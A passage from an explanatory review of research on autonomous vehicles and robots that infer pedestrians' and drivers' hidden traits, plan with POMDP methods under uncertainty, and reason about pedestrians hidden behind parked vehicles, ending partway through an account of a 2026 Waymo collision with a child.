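|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | True traits and intentions | Separate | Separate |
| (b) | True traits and intentions | Shared | Separate |
| (c) | Inferred traits and intentions | Separate | Separate |
| (d) | Inferred traits and intentions | Shared | Separate |
| (e) | True traits and intentions | Shared | Combined |

The researchers ran 1,000 test scenarios and counted a turn as complete if the car finished it within 25 seconds without a collision. Version (a) did best, with an average completion rate 76.9% higher than the same reinforcement learning method without inference. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing an encoder hurts because the policy needs information about how other drivers affect the ego car, while the inference network needs information about how those drivers treat one another. Version (c) inferred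 traits about as accurately as (a) but completed fewer turns, which they attribute to wrong inferences misleading the policy while it was still learning.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the policy used the inferred traits by altering them before the policy received them. When they changed "conservative" to "aggressive" half of the time, collisions fell and timeouts rose, because the car kept waiting for drivers who would have yielded. When they changed "aggressive" to "conservative" instead, collisions rose and timeouts fell slightly. Mistaking an aggressive driver for a conservative one is therefore the more dangerous error. But the reward in this experiment penalises a collision no more than it rewards a completed turn, so a car trained on it has much less reason than a real car to wait for strong evidence that a driver will yield.

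The full system also predicts each road user's path both with and without the ego car. The squared distance between the two paths measures how strongly the ego car influences that road user. Adding these predictions raised the completion rate further and reduced collisions. Li and colleagues report that wrong inference of internal states and inaccurate path predictions caused most of the remaining collisions. They don't separate the two causes, so it is unclear how many collisions better inference of internal states alone would prevent.

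Li and colleagues trained the car in traffic where 50% of drivers were aggressive. When they tested it with 70% and 90%, the versions with inference still completed far more turns than those without. But the network inferred nothing about pedestrians, who walked at a constant speed, had the right of way, and stopped only if something stood directly in front of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for inferring the traits of the driver behind the van than those of the pedestrian in front of it.

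### Learning traits without labels

Labels for a driver's true type are unavailable outside a simulator, so Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) inferred driver traits without them in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*. They trained one network to compress a vehicle's path into two numbers and another to rebuild the path from them. The second network receives the same two numbers at every step, which favours numbers that represent something constant along the path, such as driving style.

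Training used about 696,000 simulated paths. The two numbers then separated conservative from aggressive drivers with 98% accuracy, compared with 60% for an earlier method. In 500 test cases at a T-intersection, a policy that used them had a success rate that was, on average, within about 2 percentage points of that of a policy that knew the true types. However, the drivers were easier to tell apart than those of Ma and colleagues. Conservative drivers kept gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 metres and aggressive ones 0.3 to 0.5 metres, with no overlap.

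Liu and colleagues also disagree with Li and colleagues about how to train the policy. They rebuilt Ma and colleagues' design with a classifier that was 96% accurate, and found that a policy trained on true types failed easily when the classifier made small mistakes. Li and colleagues found that training on true traits worked better than training on inferred ones. The order of training may explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' version (c), the policy learned from an inference network that was itself still learning. Liu and colleagues trained their inference network first and then froze it, so their policy only had to adapt to a good network's errors. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

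### Inferring rewards

Another way to obtain a policy model is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates the reward function that would make someone's observed behaviour worthwhile. The robot could use it to estimate, from how the two pedestrians beside the van walk, whether each counts a car as a loss of 20 points or 60. It could then calculate what they would do with a different belief, which it couldn't do from a list of how often each type steps forward. If a horn raised the bolder pedestrian's probability of a car from 0.1 to 0.9, crossing would be worth 4 − 0.9 × 20 = −14, so that pedestrian should stop too.

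A common version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, applies to whole paths the same kind of exponential rule that Baker and colleagues applied to single actions:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ measures a feature of the path, such as time spent or distance kept from others, and each θ is the weight the person gives it. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the paths it generates have the same average feature values as the observed ones.

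Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, just as several combinations of beliefs and desires can. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) simulated a medic and an explorer searching for victims together, and tried to recover both agents' rewards from 16 recorded runs. Their method first applies the type update to a list of possible reward functions to estimate what each agent thought its partner wanted. It then infers each agent's own rewards given those beliefs.

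When the list contained only plausible approximations, the medic's recovered behaviour was about as close to the original as when the method was given the partner's true rewards. The recovered weights were much less accurate. Evacuating victims had a true weight of 0.63 but an estimated weight of 0.28. This inaccuracy matters for predicting what a pedestrian will do after a warning, because two reward functions that fit everything observed so far may predict different behaviour in a new situation. When the method assumed that each partner had the opposite of its true goals, the estimates never settled.

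*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to real people. The usual method assumes that everybody has the same reward function, but this one estimated how much weight each pedestrian gave to distance to the goal, distance to others and effort. At a busy campus intersection, the new method's predicted positions were off by 0.26 metres on average, compared with 0.40 for the usual method and 0.29 for the best trajectory-prediction network tested. On five standard, less crowded datasets, the new method's average error was 0.23 metres, slightly worse than the best network's 0.21.

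These results are good evidence that people in a crowd differ in ways that help prediction. However, the campus result rests on only 20 recorded walks, which Chandra and colleagues combined into 500 three-person scenes, so the same walks recur many times. Like Kooij and colleagues' accuracy figures, these errors measure only how well the method predicts where people walk.

More recent work feeds inferred rewards into larger prediction networks. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates how nearby drivers trade off safety, efficiency and comfort. It uses these estimates to infer the drivers' social value orientation (how much weight they give to others' interests relative to their own), which it then uses to predict their paths.

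### Real labels and changing behaviour

Researchers who want trait labels for real traffic have to define the traits themselves. *StyleDrive* (2025) does so with rules. At intersections, driving counts as aggressive if, for example, the car follows too closely, and as conservative if it moves smoothly and leaves large margins. The rules allow more assertive driving at intersections with traffic lights than at those without. Because these labels describe only how a car moved, they can't show whether a driver who followed too closely was impatient, distracted or unable to see the road ahead, and a warning might affect each of those drivers differently. Liu and colleagues add that ideas of aggressive driving vary between individuals and cultures, which makes hand-made labels noisy.

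Li and colleagues also use only two categories, conservative and aggressive. They call this a reasonable simplification but accept that human traits could be more complicated. Adding types would take more computing time and also more observations, because similar types are harder to tell apart. There may not be time to collect enough observations when a pedestrian is two steps from the road.

Most of these methods also assume, as early work did, that people don't change. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* states that drivers keep the same latent behaviour over the period it considers, and Liu and colleagues fix each driver's style for a whole episode. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), which concerns a strategy game, distinguishes aggressive, defensive, territorial and economic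 opponents but updates the probability of each type only between matches. This suits an opponent who returns for another match, but a delivery robot may meet a pedestrian only once.

With the earlier numbers, the robot can update too slowly when a pedestrian's behaviour changes. Suppose a pedestrian waits beside the van for ten time steps, then sees their bus pull in across the road and starts to hurry. The ten pauses have cut the odds of "reckless" to about one in a million. The pedestrian would have to take ten steps forward before the robot again assigned the two types equal probability, and would be in the road long before that.

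The robot can avoid this by allowing for a change of type. If it assumes a 0.05 chance of switching at each time step, its probability for "reckless" levels off at about 0.02 during the wait. One step forward then raises it to 0.22, a second to 0.57 and a third to 0.84. But the robot can then never become quite certain of anyone's type, however long it watches them.

Detecting a change in another agent's behaviour may not be enough, because the ego agent may also need to change its own policy. *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) represents the other agent's behaviour with a parameter and treats each value of it as a different environment for the ego agent. For example, a robot that has learned to move past patient pedestrians may need a different policy once one of them starts to hurry.

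## Choosing actions while unsure what others will do

An ego agent must use its beliefs about other agents to choose an action. Suppose the ego agent is now the car, and it can see the pedestrian at the kerb just past the van. Braking carries a penalty of 1 and a collision carries a penalty of 100. A cautious pedestrian steps in front of the car with probability 0.001 and a reckless one with probability 0.5. After the type update described earlier, the car assigns "reckless" a probability of 0.1. A planner that assumes the most likely type calculates an expected penalty of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 for driving on, so it drives on. A planner that weighs both types calculates 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.09, so it brakes.

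Bandyopadhyay, Jie and colleagues warn in *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance* that planning for a pedestrian's most likely behaviour often fails to produce a safe strategy. The failure can take a few seconds to show, as Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) illustrate in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*. In their example, a car assigns probability 0.51 to a pedestrian staying on the pavement and 0.49 to the pedestrian crossing, so it accelerates to get past. The pedestrian then starts to turn, the probability of crossing rises to 0.65, and the car brakes, but it is now going too fast to stop in time. To avoid this, a planner has to account for the information it may soon receive and whether the car will still be able to respond.

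### Five planners

Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared five planners in simulated freeway traffic. All five use the same basic search method but treat other drivers' hidden traits differently. The example of the pedestrian at the kerb illustrates the differences.

The simplest planner predicts that everyone will behave like the average person, regardless of what each individual has done. If the average pedestrian is fairly cautious, a car using this planner will drive past reckless pedestrians as if they were cautious too.

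The second treats all variation between people as noise, as if everyone drew new traits at random in each time step. At every step, it gives this pedestrian a 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05 chance of stepping out, however long they have waited, so it keeps braking. A planner that updated its belief would assign a probability of only 0.014 to the pedestrian being reckless after they had waited for three steps. Driving on would then have an expected cost of 0.79, less than the cost of braking.

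The third planner does update its belief, but then plans as if each person had exactly the mean of the estimated traits. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (reckless), this pedestrian's mean is 0.1, so the planner treats them as slightly careless and ignores the small chance that they are very dangerous. If each tenth of the scale multiplies the chance of stepping out by the same factor, someone at 0.1 steps out with probability 0.0019. The expected loss is then 0.19, and the car drives on.

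The fourth, *QMDP*, avoids that mistake. Sunberg and Kochenderfer trace it to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It works out the value of an action separately for each possible state and averages the results using the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × Q_MDP(s, a)

Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s if the agent can see the whole state from the next step onwards. QMDP therefore assumes that all uncertainty vanishes after one step. In the opening example, an agent using QMDP takes both types into account and decides to brake.

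The assumption leads to poor choices when the car has time to find out more. Suppose it has one time step before it must decide whether to brake. It can keep its speed and learn nothing, or ease off briefly for a penalty of 0.3, which reveals the pedestrian's type because only a reckless one starts to walk. It can then drive past a cautious pedestrian, with an expected penalty of 0.1, or brake for a reckless one, with a penalty of 1. The average is 0.19. QMDP assumes the car will learn the type whichever action it takes, so it estimates a penalty of 0.19 for keeping speed and 0.49 for easing off. The car therefore keeps its speed, learns nothing and has to brake, for a penalty of 1. A planner that accounted for the car staying uncertain at full speed would ease off, for an average penalty of 0.49.

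The fifth planner, *POMCPOW*, is a full POMDP tree search and can make this kind of choice.

| Planner | Assumption about others' traits | Learns by watching | Acts to gain information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | Everyone is average | No | No |
| All variation as noise | Traits change at random at each step | No | No |
| Mean estimate | Each person has the mean estimated traits | Yes | No |
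| QMDP | Traits are uncertain now but known after one step | Yes | No |
| POMCPOW | Traits stay uncertain until observations narrow them | Yes | Yes, when it is worth the cost |

### Searching a tree of beliefs

POMCPOW builds on *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures and keeps the results in a branching tree. Each simulation starts by drawing one guess at the hidden state from the current belief, such as "this pedestrian is reckless". The planner tries an action, simulates what the pedestrian does and what the car would then observe, and repeats this further into the future. At the end, it adds the total reward to a running average for each action it tried. To decide which action to try next, it picks the one with the highest

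Q + c √(ln N ÷ N_a)

where Q is the action's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, N_a is how many of them tried this action, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

Positions and speeds are continuous, so no two simulations produce the same observation. Without a limit, every simulation would start a new branch, and the tree would never grow deeper than one step. *Progressive widening* solves this by limiting the number of branches after an action to k × N_a^α, where N_a is the number of times the search has tried that action. With the freeway study's values of 4.5 for k and 0.1 for α, an action tried 1,000 times has about nine branches.

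Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) showed in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* that widening alone creates another problem. Suppose one simulation draws a reckless pedestrian, who moves 0.412 metres. No other simulation produces exactly that movement, so the new branch contains a single guess about the pedestrian, and from there on the planner treats the pedestrian as certainly reckless. The search in effect assumes that one observation reveals everything, as QMDP does. They proved that the estimated values from a slightly modified version of this algorithm converge to those of QMDP, so more computing time does not fix the problem.

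POMCPOW lets several guesses share a branch and weights each by how likely it was to produce the observation. A cautious pedestrian might also have moved 0.412 metres, so the guess that the pedestrian is cautious stays in the branch with a lower weight. The simulated car remains unsure, and an action that would reduce its uncertainty can have a higher value. When the later freeway study appeared, nobody had yet proved that POMCPOW converges to the best possible policy.

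### The freeway experiments

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, first measured how much a car could gain from knowing other drivers' traits. The car started in the right-hand lane of a four-lane freeway and had to reach the far left lane as quickly as possible. A planner that was given every driver's true traits set the upper limit, and one that assumed average drivers set the baseline. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each setting of the trade-off between speed and safety.

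When drivers' traits were independent, the all-knowing planner reached the lane in half the baseline's time, 9.0 seconds sooner, with both planners causing an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run. A tree search over the car's belief about those traits closed about half of this gap, while planning on the single most likely set of traits was hardly better than the baseline. When the traits were perfectly correlated, both methods matched the all-knowing planner. The tree search used widening without weights, so it probably behaved much like QMDP.

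The later study by Sunberg and Kochenderfer used POMCPOW and a stricter task. The car had to complete its three lane changes within 1,000 metres. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle, including the human-driven ones, braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s. Counting other drivers' braking matters because a car that forces its way in can make others brake without braking itself. The simulation did not allow collisions because the researchers had no suitable model of how people drive just before a crash.

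The planner received 1 point for reaching the target lane and lost λ points for unsafe events. The researchers tried five values of λ from 0.5 to 8 and ran 5,000 simulations for each, which gave every planner a curve of success against safety. They could then compare planners without deciding how much safety is worth.

The planner that assumed average drivers often reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations. The planner that treated variation as noise was safe but never succeeded more than 80% of the time. Planning on the mean estimate usually beat both but was still overconfident, and QMDP did better still. Compared with the simpler baselines, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%.

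POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some conditions. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car could complete its task without sacrificing performance to gather information, so being able to seek information helped little. The study is therefore strong evidence for planning with uncertainty but weaker evidence for acting to reduce it.

Which planner was good enough depended largely on how correlated the drivers' traits were, because a driver's speed is a good guide to the other traits only if they are correlated with it. When the traits were perfectly correlated, the mean estimate soon came close to the true values. This left little uncertainty for a better planner to handle, so QMDP, POMCPOW and the planner that used the mean all performed nearly as well as the all-knowing planner. When the traits were independent, QMDP clearly beat the planner that used the mean, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, and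 all three fell well short of the all-knowing planner.

For two of the simpler planners, a heavier penalty for unsafe events sometimes led to more unsafe runs. A likely reason is that the car drove more cautiously and so spent longer on the road, leaving more time for its inaccurate model to make a wrong prediction. Hard braking per kilometre did fall in these cases.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested planners whose assumptions about the population were wrong. Getting the correlation wrong did little harm. Performance dropped considerably when drivers' traits varied more widely than the planners assumed, but almost not at all when they varied less. For example, the planners assumed that drivers wanted to stay between 1 and 2 seconds behind the car in front, while the true range in the wider test was 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

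This asymmetry makes sense given how the particle filter works. If every guess lies between 1 and 2 seconds, the filter can never arrive at an estimate of 0.5, so the planner keeps treating the most aggressive drivers as milder than they are. If the range is too wide, the filter starts with some guesses that fit nobody and discards them as observations come in. A designer who is unsure how reckless pedestrians can be should therefore include some who are more reckless than seems likely.

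All these results come from simulations in which the planner used the same driving equations as the simulated drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer consider this the study's main weakness, because the equations were designed to reproduce traffic flow, not individual behaviour.

### Driving through a crowd

Bai and colleagues tested POMDP planning on a real self-driving golf cart in a busy campus plaza. The hidden variable was each pedestrian's goal, which could be a destination, such as a shop entrance or a bus stop, or standing still. The cart updated its belief from how people moved and kept the probability of every goal above zero, so it could respond when someone changed their mind.

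To save computing time, the researchers had one algorithm choose a path and the POMDP planner, DESPOT, choose only whether to accelerate, hold speed or slow down along it. DESPOT took the six nearest pedestrians into account, but there were still about 10³¹ possible observations. It draws a fixed number of scenarios in advance, each with a starting state and a sequence of random outcomes, and searches only the branches that these scenarios reach. It made three decisions a second.

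In one test, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. "Standing still" became the most likely goal, but the cart kept slowing because the other goals still had substantial probability and a mistake would have been serious. It accelerated past the pedestrian only when "standing still" became more certain.

Bai and colleagues then compared the POMDP planner with a simple controller that reacted only to the distance of the nearest pedestrian, using more than 10,000 simulated trials. They counted a near miss when the cart came within half a metre of someone at over 1 m/s. The near-miss rate was 0.0043 with the planner and 0.0192 with the simple controller, and the average journey took 38.6 seconds with the planner and 48.4 with the controller. They acknowledge that the controller was a weak baseline. The simulated pedestrians were recordings, so they could not react to the cart.

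Later planners added such reactions. *PORCA* (2018) combined hidden goals with a model of how pedestrians and vehicles avoid one another. *LeTS-Drive* (2019) used the same pedestrian model and planned steering as well as speed. People do not always react, so *SUMMIT* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2020) added a second hidden variable for attention. Each road user is either attentive and helps to avoid a collision, or distracted and continues along their path at the same speed. The planner infers each road user's route and attention together from how they move.

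Luo and colleagues tested the planner in simulated city traffic full of aggressive drivers.

| Method | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple look-ahead with a fixed rule | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Collision avoidance without planning ahead | 2.0 | 5.53 |
| POMDP planner | 0.69 | 4.53 |

The POMDP planner has about a third as many collisions per kilometre as simple look-ahead. Its advantage is smaller per step, because it covers more than twice the distance in each step. It is still far from safe, since 0.69 collisions per 1,000 steps, at three steps a second, is about one every eight minutes.

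Attention in this model is also simpler than the awareness discussed earlier, because Luo and colleagues assume that it stays fixed during an encounter. A pedestrian stepping out from behind the van may notice the car at any moment. Their reward function penalises the car for colliding, driving slowly and braking, but not for making other people brake or jump back. A planner that assigns a high probability to a pedestrian being attentive can therefore earn more reward by driving on and leaving the pedestrian to get out of the way. Counting hard braking by anyone, as the freeway study does, would discourage this.

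*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) kept both hidden variables and let the planner choose the car's path as well as its acceleration.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Better inference helps little if the planner can't consider the right actions. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) found that a robot reached a fixed destination faster when its planner searched over both steering and speed than when it adjusted speed along a path chosen in advance. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (Gupta, Aladum and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for a delivery robot that had to reach a moving customer through a crowd. The robot did not know which corner of a 50 × 50 metre area each person was heading for. All the planners inferred this the same way and had half a second per decision.

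With 50 people in the area, the planners performed similarly. A safety violation meant moving while within 1 metre of anyone. With 200 people, the robot that searched over steering and speed together reached the customer without a violation in 97% of 500 trials. The better of two planners that fixed the path first did so in 66%. A planner that can only change speed has to slow down or stop when people block its path, even if there is room to go round them. But the simulated people walked straight towards their corners and ignored the robot, as the planners assumed, so a real crowd would be harder to predict.

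*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) returned to the simpler QMDP assumption to plan faster. Once the first action is fixed, QMDP can treat each sampled future as a separate problem, so a processor can solve many at once. On nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, Vec-QMDP needed 14 milliseconds per plan. On the hardest set of scenes with reactive traffic, it scored 84.2, compared with 82.8 for a planner that searched a fuller belief tree and took 259 milliseconds.

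That result doesn't show that seeking information is useless. Going by the reported speeds, Vec-QMDP examined roughly eight times as many futures per plan as the slower planner, which could account for its higher score. In the benchmark's non-reactive mode, other road users replay recorded movements, so a car can't learn anything by slowing down to see how they respond. Jin and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it gives up deep information gathering. In a separate test that rewards exploration, they partly made up for this loss by adding a bonus for reducing uncertainty.

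Fast planners can also miss rare dangers because they sample a limited number of futures. Jin and colleagues used 64. If a pedestrian has a 0.01 chance of being reckless, a random sample of that size contains no reckless version of the pedestrian about half the time. When Vec-QMDP refines its chosen path, it samples hazardous behaviour more often and gives those samples less weight, so the plan accounts for the danger without exaggerating its probability.

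A car's movements also influence what pedestrians do. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes a planner for a car facing a pedestrian who may be cautious or reckless. The planner gathers information about the pedestrian's intentions when doing so is worthwhile, and can also use the car's actions to influence the pedestrian. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) models this influence explicitly. Its planner proposes a way for the car to move, estimates the probability that the pedestrian will cross in response, and checks whether the movement is likely to produce the intended reaction. It also penalises movements that are worse for the pedestrian, such as those that make the pedestrian wait. The planner has been demonstrated only in simulated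 encounters, where the pedestrian's response to a slowing car is part of the model.

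## Driving past places where a pedestrian may be hidden

The planners described so far respond to people the car has already detected. A car approaching the parked van can't detect whether anyone is behind it. The planner's hidden state therefore needs another yes-or-no variable for whether a pedestrian is there, and the planner needs a belief about that variable before it can reason about the pedestrian's policy.

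### What an empty view tells the car

Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.20 that someone is behind the van. As it gets closer, it can see into a quarter of the places where a person could be standing, and all of them are empty. If a pedestrian is equally likely to be in any of the places, the chance of this observation is 0.75 with a pedestrian there and 1 without. Bayes' rule gives

0.20 × 0.75 ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.16

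The belief that a pedestrian is hidden hardly changes. Seeing three quarters of the places empty would lower it to about 0.06, and only seeing all of them empty would lower it to zero. The last places to come into view are usually those close behind the far end of the van, where a pedestrian is likely to step out.

The car has to choose its speed before it has that view. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus the braking distance:

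d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

With a reaction time t of 0.5 seconds and a braking deceleration a of 7 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 5 + 7.1 ≈ 12 metres to stop. At 6 m/s it needs 3 + 2.6 = 5.6 metres. If someone steps out 8 metres ahead, the slower car stops with more than 2 metres to spare, while the faster one hits them at about 7.6 m/s.

The car should slow down only if its existence belief is high enough. In the previous section, the penalty was 1 for braking and 100 for a collision. If a hidden pedestrian has a 0.1 chance of stepping out too late for the car to stop at its current speed, an existence belief of 0.16 gives an expected penalty of 1.6 for keeping speed. This is more than the penalty for braking, so the car should slow down. With an existence belief of 0.06, the expected penalty is only 0.6, and the car can keep its speed.

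### Particles that may or may not contain a pedestrian

In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) built a planner around such a belief. Their system represents it with a particle filter, the method used to estimate drivers' traits in earlier sections. Each particle is a guess about whether a pedestrian exists and, if so, where they started and how they are moving. The belief that a pedestrian exists is the total weight of the particles that include one.

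Within each particle, a *Kalman filter* tracks the pedestrian's position and motion. It keeps a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, projects both forward at each step, and corrects them whenever the car measures the pedestrian's position. This means the particles don't have to cover every possible position and speed by guesswork, and the main experiments needed only 100 particles.

The filter doesn't explicitly estimate the pedestrian's behavioural parameters, such as aggressiveness or how near the car must be before the pedestrian sets off, but accounts for them through random variation in the transition model. This matters little while the pedestrian is hidden, since there is no behaviour to learn from. Once the pedestrian appears, however, the system can't infer that this person is reckless and use that in later predictions. It also has no variable for whether the pedestrian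 has noticed the car.

### Active inference

Chen and colleagues base the system on *active inference*, a theory from computational neuroscience in which perception and action both minimise a quantity called free energy. For perception, the quantity is

F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] − log P(o)

The first term measures how far the agent's belief Q about the hidden state s is from the exact Bayesian posterior after observation o. The second measures how surprising the observation is. The agent has already received the observation, so changing Q cannot affect the second term. Minimising F therefore means bringing Q as close as possible to the posterior. In practice the particle filter does this, much as it would in any other POMDP.

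The theory differs more in how it chooses actions. The agent picks the plan π with the lowest *expected free energy*:

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D_KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

In the first term, P(o) expresses the designer's preferences as probabilities. Good progress gets a high probability and a collision gets a very low one, so log P(o) works like a reward. The second term is the value of information, measured by how much the agent expects its observations to change its belief.

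Chen and colleagues simplify the second term to the entropy of a single question, whether the pedestrian will be visible at a given step. If p is the total weight of the particles that predict a visible pedestrian, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose the existence belief is 0.20. If the car's path stays close to the van, the hiding places remain out of sight, so the car is predicted to see nobody in every particle and H is 0. A path that swings out enough to reveal half of the hiding places gives p = 0.10 and H = 0.33, and one that reveals all of them gives H = 0.50. The car therefore has a reason to move out for a better view, even if this slightly delays it.

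Tree-search planners such as POMCPOW don't need such a term, because they plan different later actions for different observations. Chen and colleagues' planner compares fixed sequences of accelerations. Seeing a pedestrian can't change what the car does later in a sequence, so information has no value unless the objective rewards it. The planner samples 100 sequences, scores each against all the particles, and samples again near the better ones, repeating this process eight times. It then averages the candidates, giving better ones more weight, carries out the first action, and plans again. Each decision takes about 18 milliseconds on a graphics card.

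### Keeping the belief alive behind the van

A particle filter can lose track of a hidden pedestrian because time passes. Suppose its model gives anyone behind the van a 0.5 probability of walking into view each second. Each second in which nobody appears halves the odds that someone is there. A belief of 0.20 falls to 0.11, 0.06 and then 0.03, even though the car has seen no more of the hiding places than it had at the start. If a pedestrian is standing there waiting, the filter's estimate of the probability that someone is there will be lowest when the car arrives.

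*Conditional reset* prevents this. At each step, if the car hasn't seen a pedestrian and a particle's pedestrian would be out of sight at both their predicted and starting positions, the filter moves that pedestrian back to the start. The imagined pedestrian stays behind the van and the particle keeps its weight. Once the car can see that the starting position is empty, the reset no longer applies and the particle loses weight. The belief then falls only as the car's view improves, as in the calculation with the quarter of the hiding places.

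Chen and colleagues justify the reset by arguing that a belief shouldn't change without informative evidence. But if most people behind vans are moving, several seconds without anyone appearing is evidence that nobody is there. The reset discards that evidence, which errs on the side of caution. The downside doesn't show up in their simulator, because its pedestrians stand still until the car comes within a set distance, between 10 and 25 metres, much as the reset assumes.

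The experimental support for the reset is also limited. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with one scenario, run with and without the reset, and report no collision rates for the comparison. Without the reset, the existence belief fell to zero and the car accelerated, first detected the pedestrian after about 4.2 seconds, and hit them. With it, the car slowed down and passed safely.

### Planning for a surge, a reversal or a freeze

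Even when the system is certain that a pedestrian is there, the pedestrian may move unexpectedly. *Hypothesis injection* makes the planner consider unusual movements. Before each planning step, the system copies its belief and gives a fraction of the particles in the copy an abnormal behaviour, in which the pedestrian suddenly surges forward, turns back or freezes. The other particles follow the normal model. The planner scores its candidate sequences against the altered copy, while the filter keeps updating the original, so it never treats the imagined behaviour as evidence.

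The injected particles keep their full weight, unlike the extra hazardous samples in Vec-QMDP. With an injection ratio of 0.3, the planner is deliberately pessimistic, acting as if nearly a third of its guesses involved someone behaving abnormally.

### Results in simulation

In the simulations, a car starts at 10 m/s and approaches an obstacle the size of a bus, with a pedestrian hidden at its far end. Chen and colleagues programmed five kinds of pedestrian and randomised their speeds, positions and timing. They compared their system with three others. A reactive planner responds only to pedestrians it can see. A rule-based planner adds a rule to slow to a constant low speed near the obstacle. The third, PPO-LSTM, is a neural network with a memory of past observations, trained by reinforcement learning without any explicit belief. They ran each system 600 times in total.

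| Collision rate by type of pedestrian | Reactive | Rule-based | Reinforcement learning | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates in the road | 63.3% | 15.0% | 59.2% | 3.3% |
| Starts slowly, then accelerates | 100% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| Turns back | 67.5% | 20.8% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Stops in the road | 80.0% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| Rushes out at the last moment | 100% | 86.7% | 0% | 0% |
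| All five | 82.2% | 41.3% | 27.5% | 5.3% |
| Average time of successful runs | 6.5 s | 7.8 s | 4.2 s | 8.7 s |

The reinforcement learning agent's perfect score against the pedestrian who rushes out overstates how well it drives. It had learned to swerve round the obstacle and get past quickly, on almost the same path no matter when the pedestrian appeared. This worked when the pedestrian set off very late, but failed in more than half of the runs with a hesitant pedestrian. It is also a poor way to drive near people.

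These pedestrians are extreme, with top speeds of 4 to 8 m/s, from a run to a sprint, and accelerations of 4 to 8 m/s². At 6 m/s², a pedestrian covers the 4 metres from the hiding place to the centre of the car's path in just over a second. A car at 10 m/s travels about 12 metres in that time. The collision rates are therefore useful for comparing the four systems but are a poor guide to how often any of them would hit someone on a real street.

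Chen and colleagues also varied the starting belief and the injection ratio, and most of the safety came from the starting belief. With the injection ratio at 0.3, a car that began with an existence belief of 0 crashed in 75.0% of runs, almost as often as the reactive planner. The rate fell to 29.3% with a starting belief of 0.2, 12.0% with 0.4 and 5.3% with 0.8, and the average successful run lengthened from 6.4 to 8.7 seconds.

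But every simulated run contains a pedestrian, so a high starting belief is always right in this test, and the only drawback to raising it is a slower drive. On real streets most parked vans hide nobody, and a car that assigned a probability of 0.8 to a pedestrian behind each one would drive very slowly. At the lower starting belief of 0.2, the system's collision rate was about the same as the reinforcement learning agent's. The experiment is good evidence that an existence belief makes a car slow down in time, but it can't show how high that belief should be.

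Hypothesis injection had a smaller effect. With the starting belief at 0.8, the collision rate was 9.5% without injection, 7.7% at a ratio of 0.1, 5.3% at 0.3 and 2.3% at 0.8. Injection helped most when pedestrians changed their movement abruptly. For those who accelerated, the rate rose from 19.2% without injection to 24.2% at a ratio of 0.1, but fell to 1.7% at the highest ratio. For those who turned back, a ratio of 0.3 led to slightly fewer collisions than 0.8. With only 120 runs per type of pedestrian, some of the cases where a higher ratio led to more collisions may be due to chance.

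Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used few baselines and idealised simulations, and that their method, unlike reachability analysis, can't guarantee safety. They suggest that a real car could get its starting belief from a model that interprets images. When a bus has stopped at a crosswalk, for example, the model might assign a high probability to a hidden pedestrian.

### The Santa Monica collision

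A crash on 23 January 2026 shows why the starting belief should depend on the setting. At about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

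The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account based on video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path.

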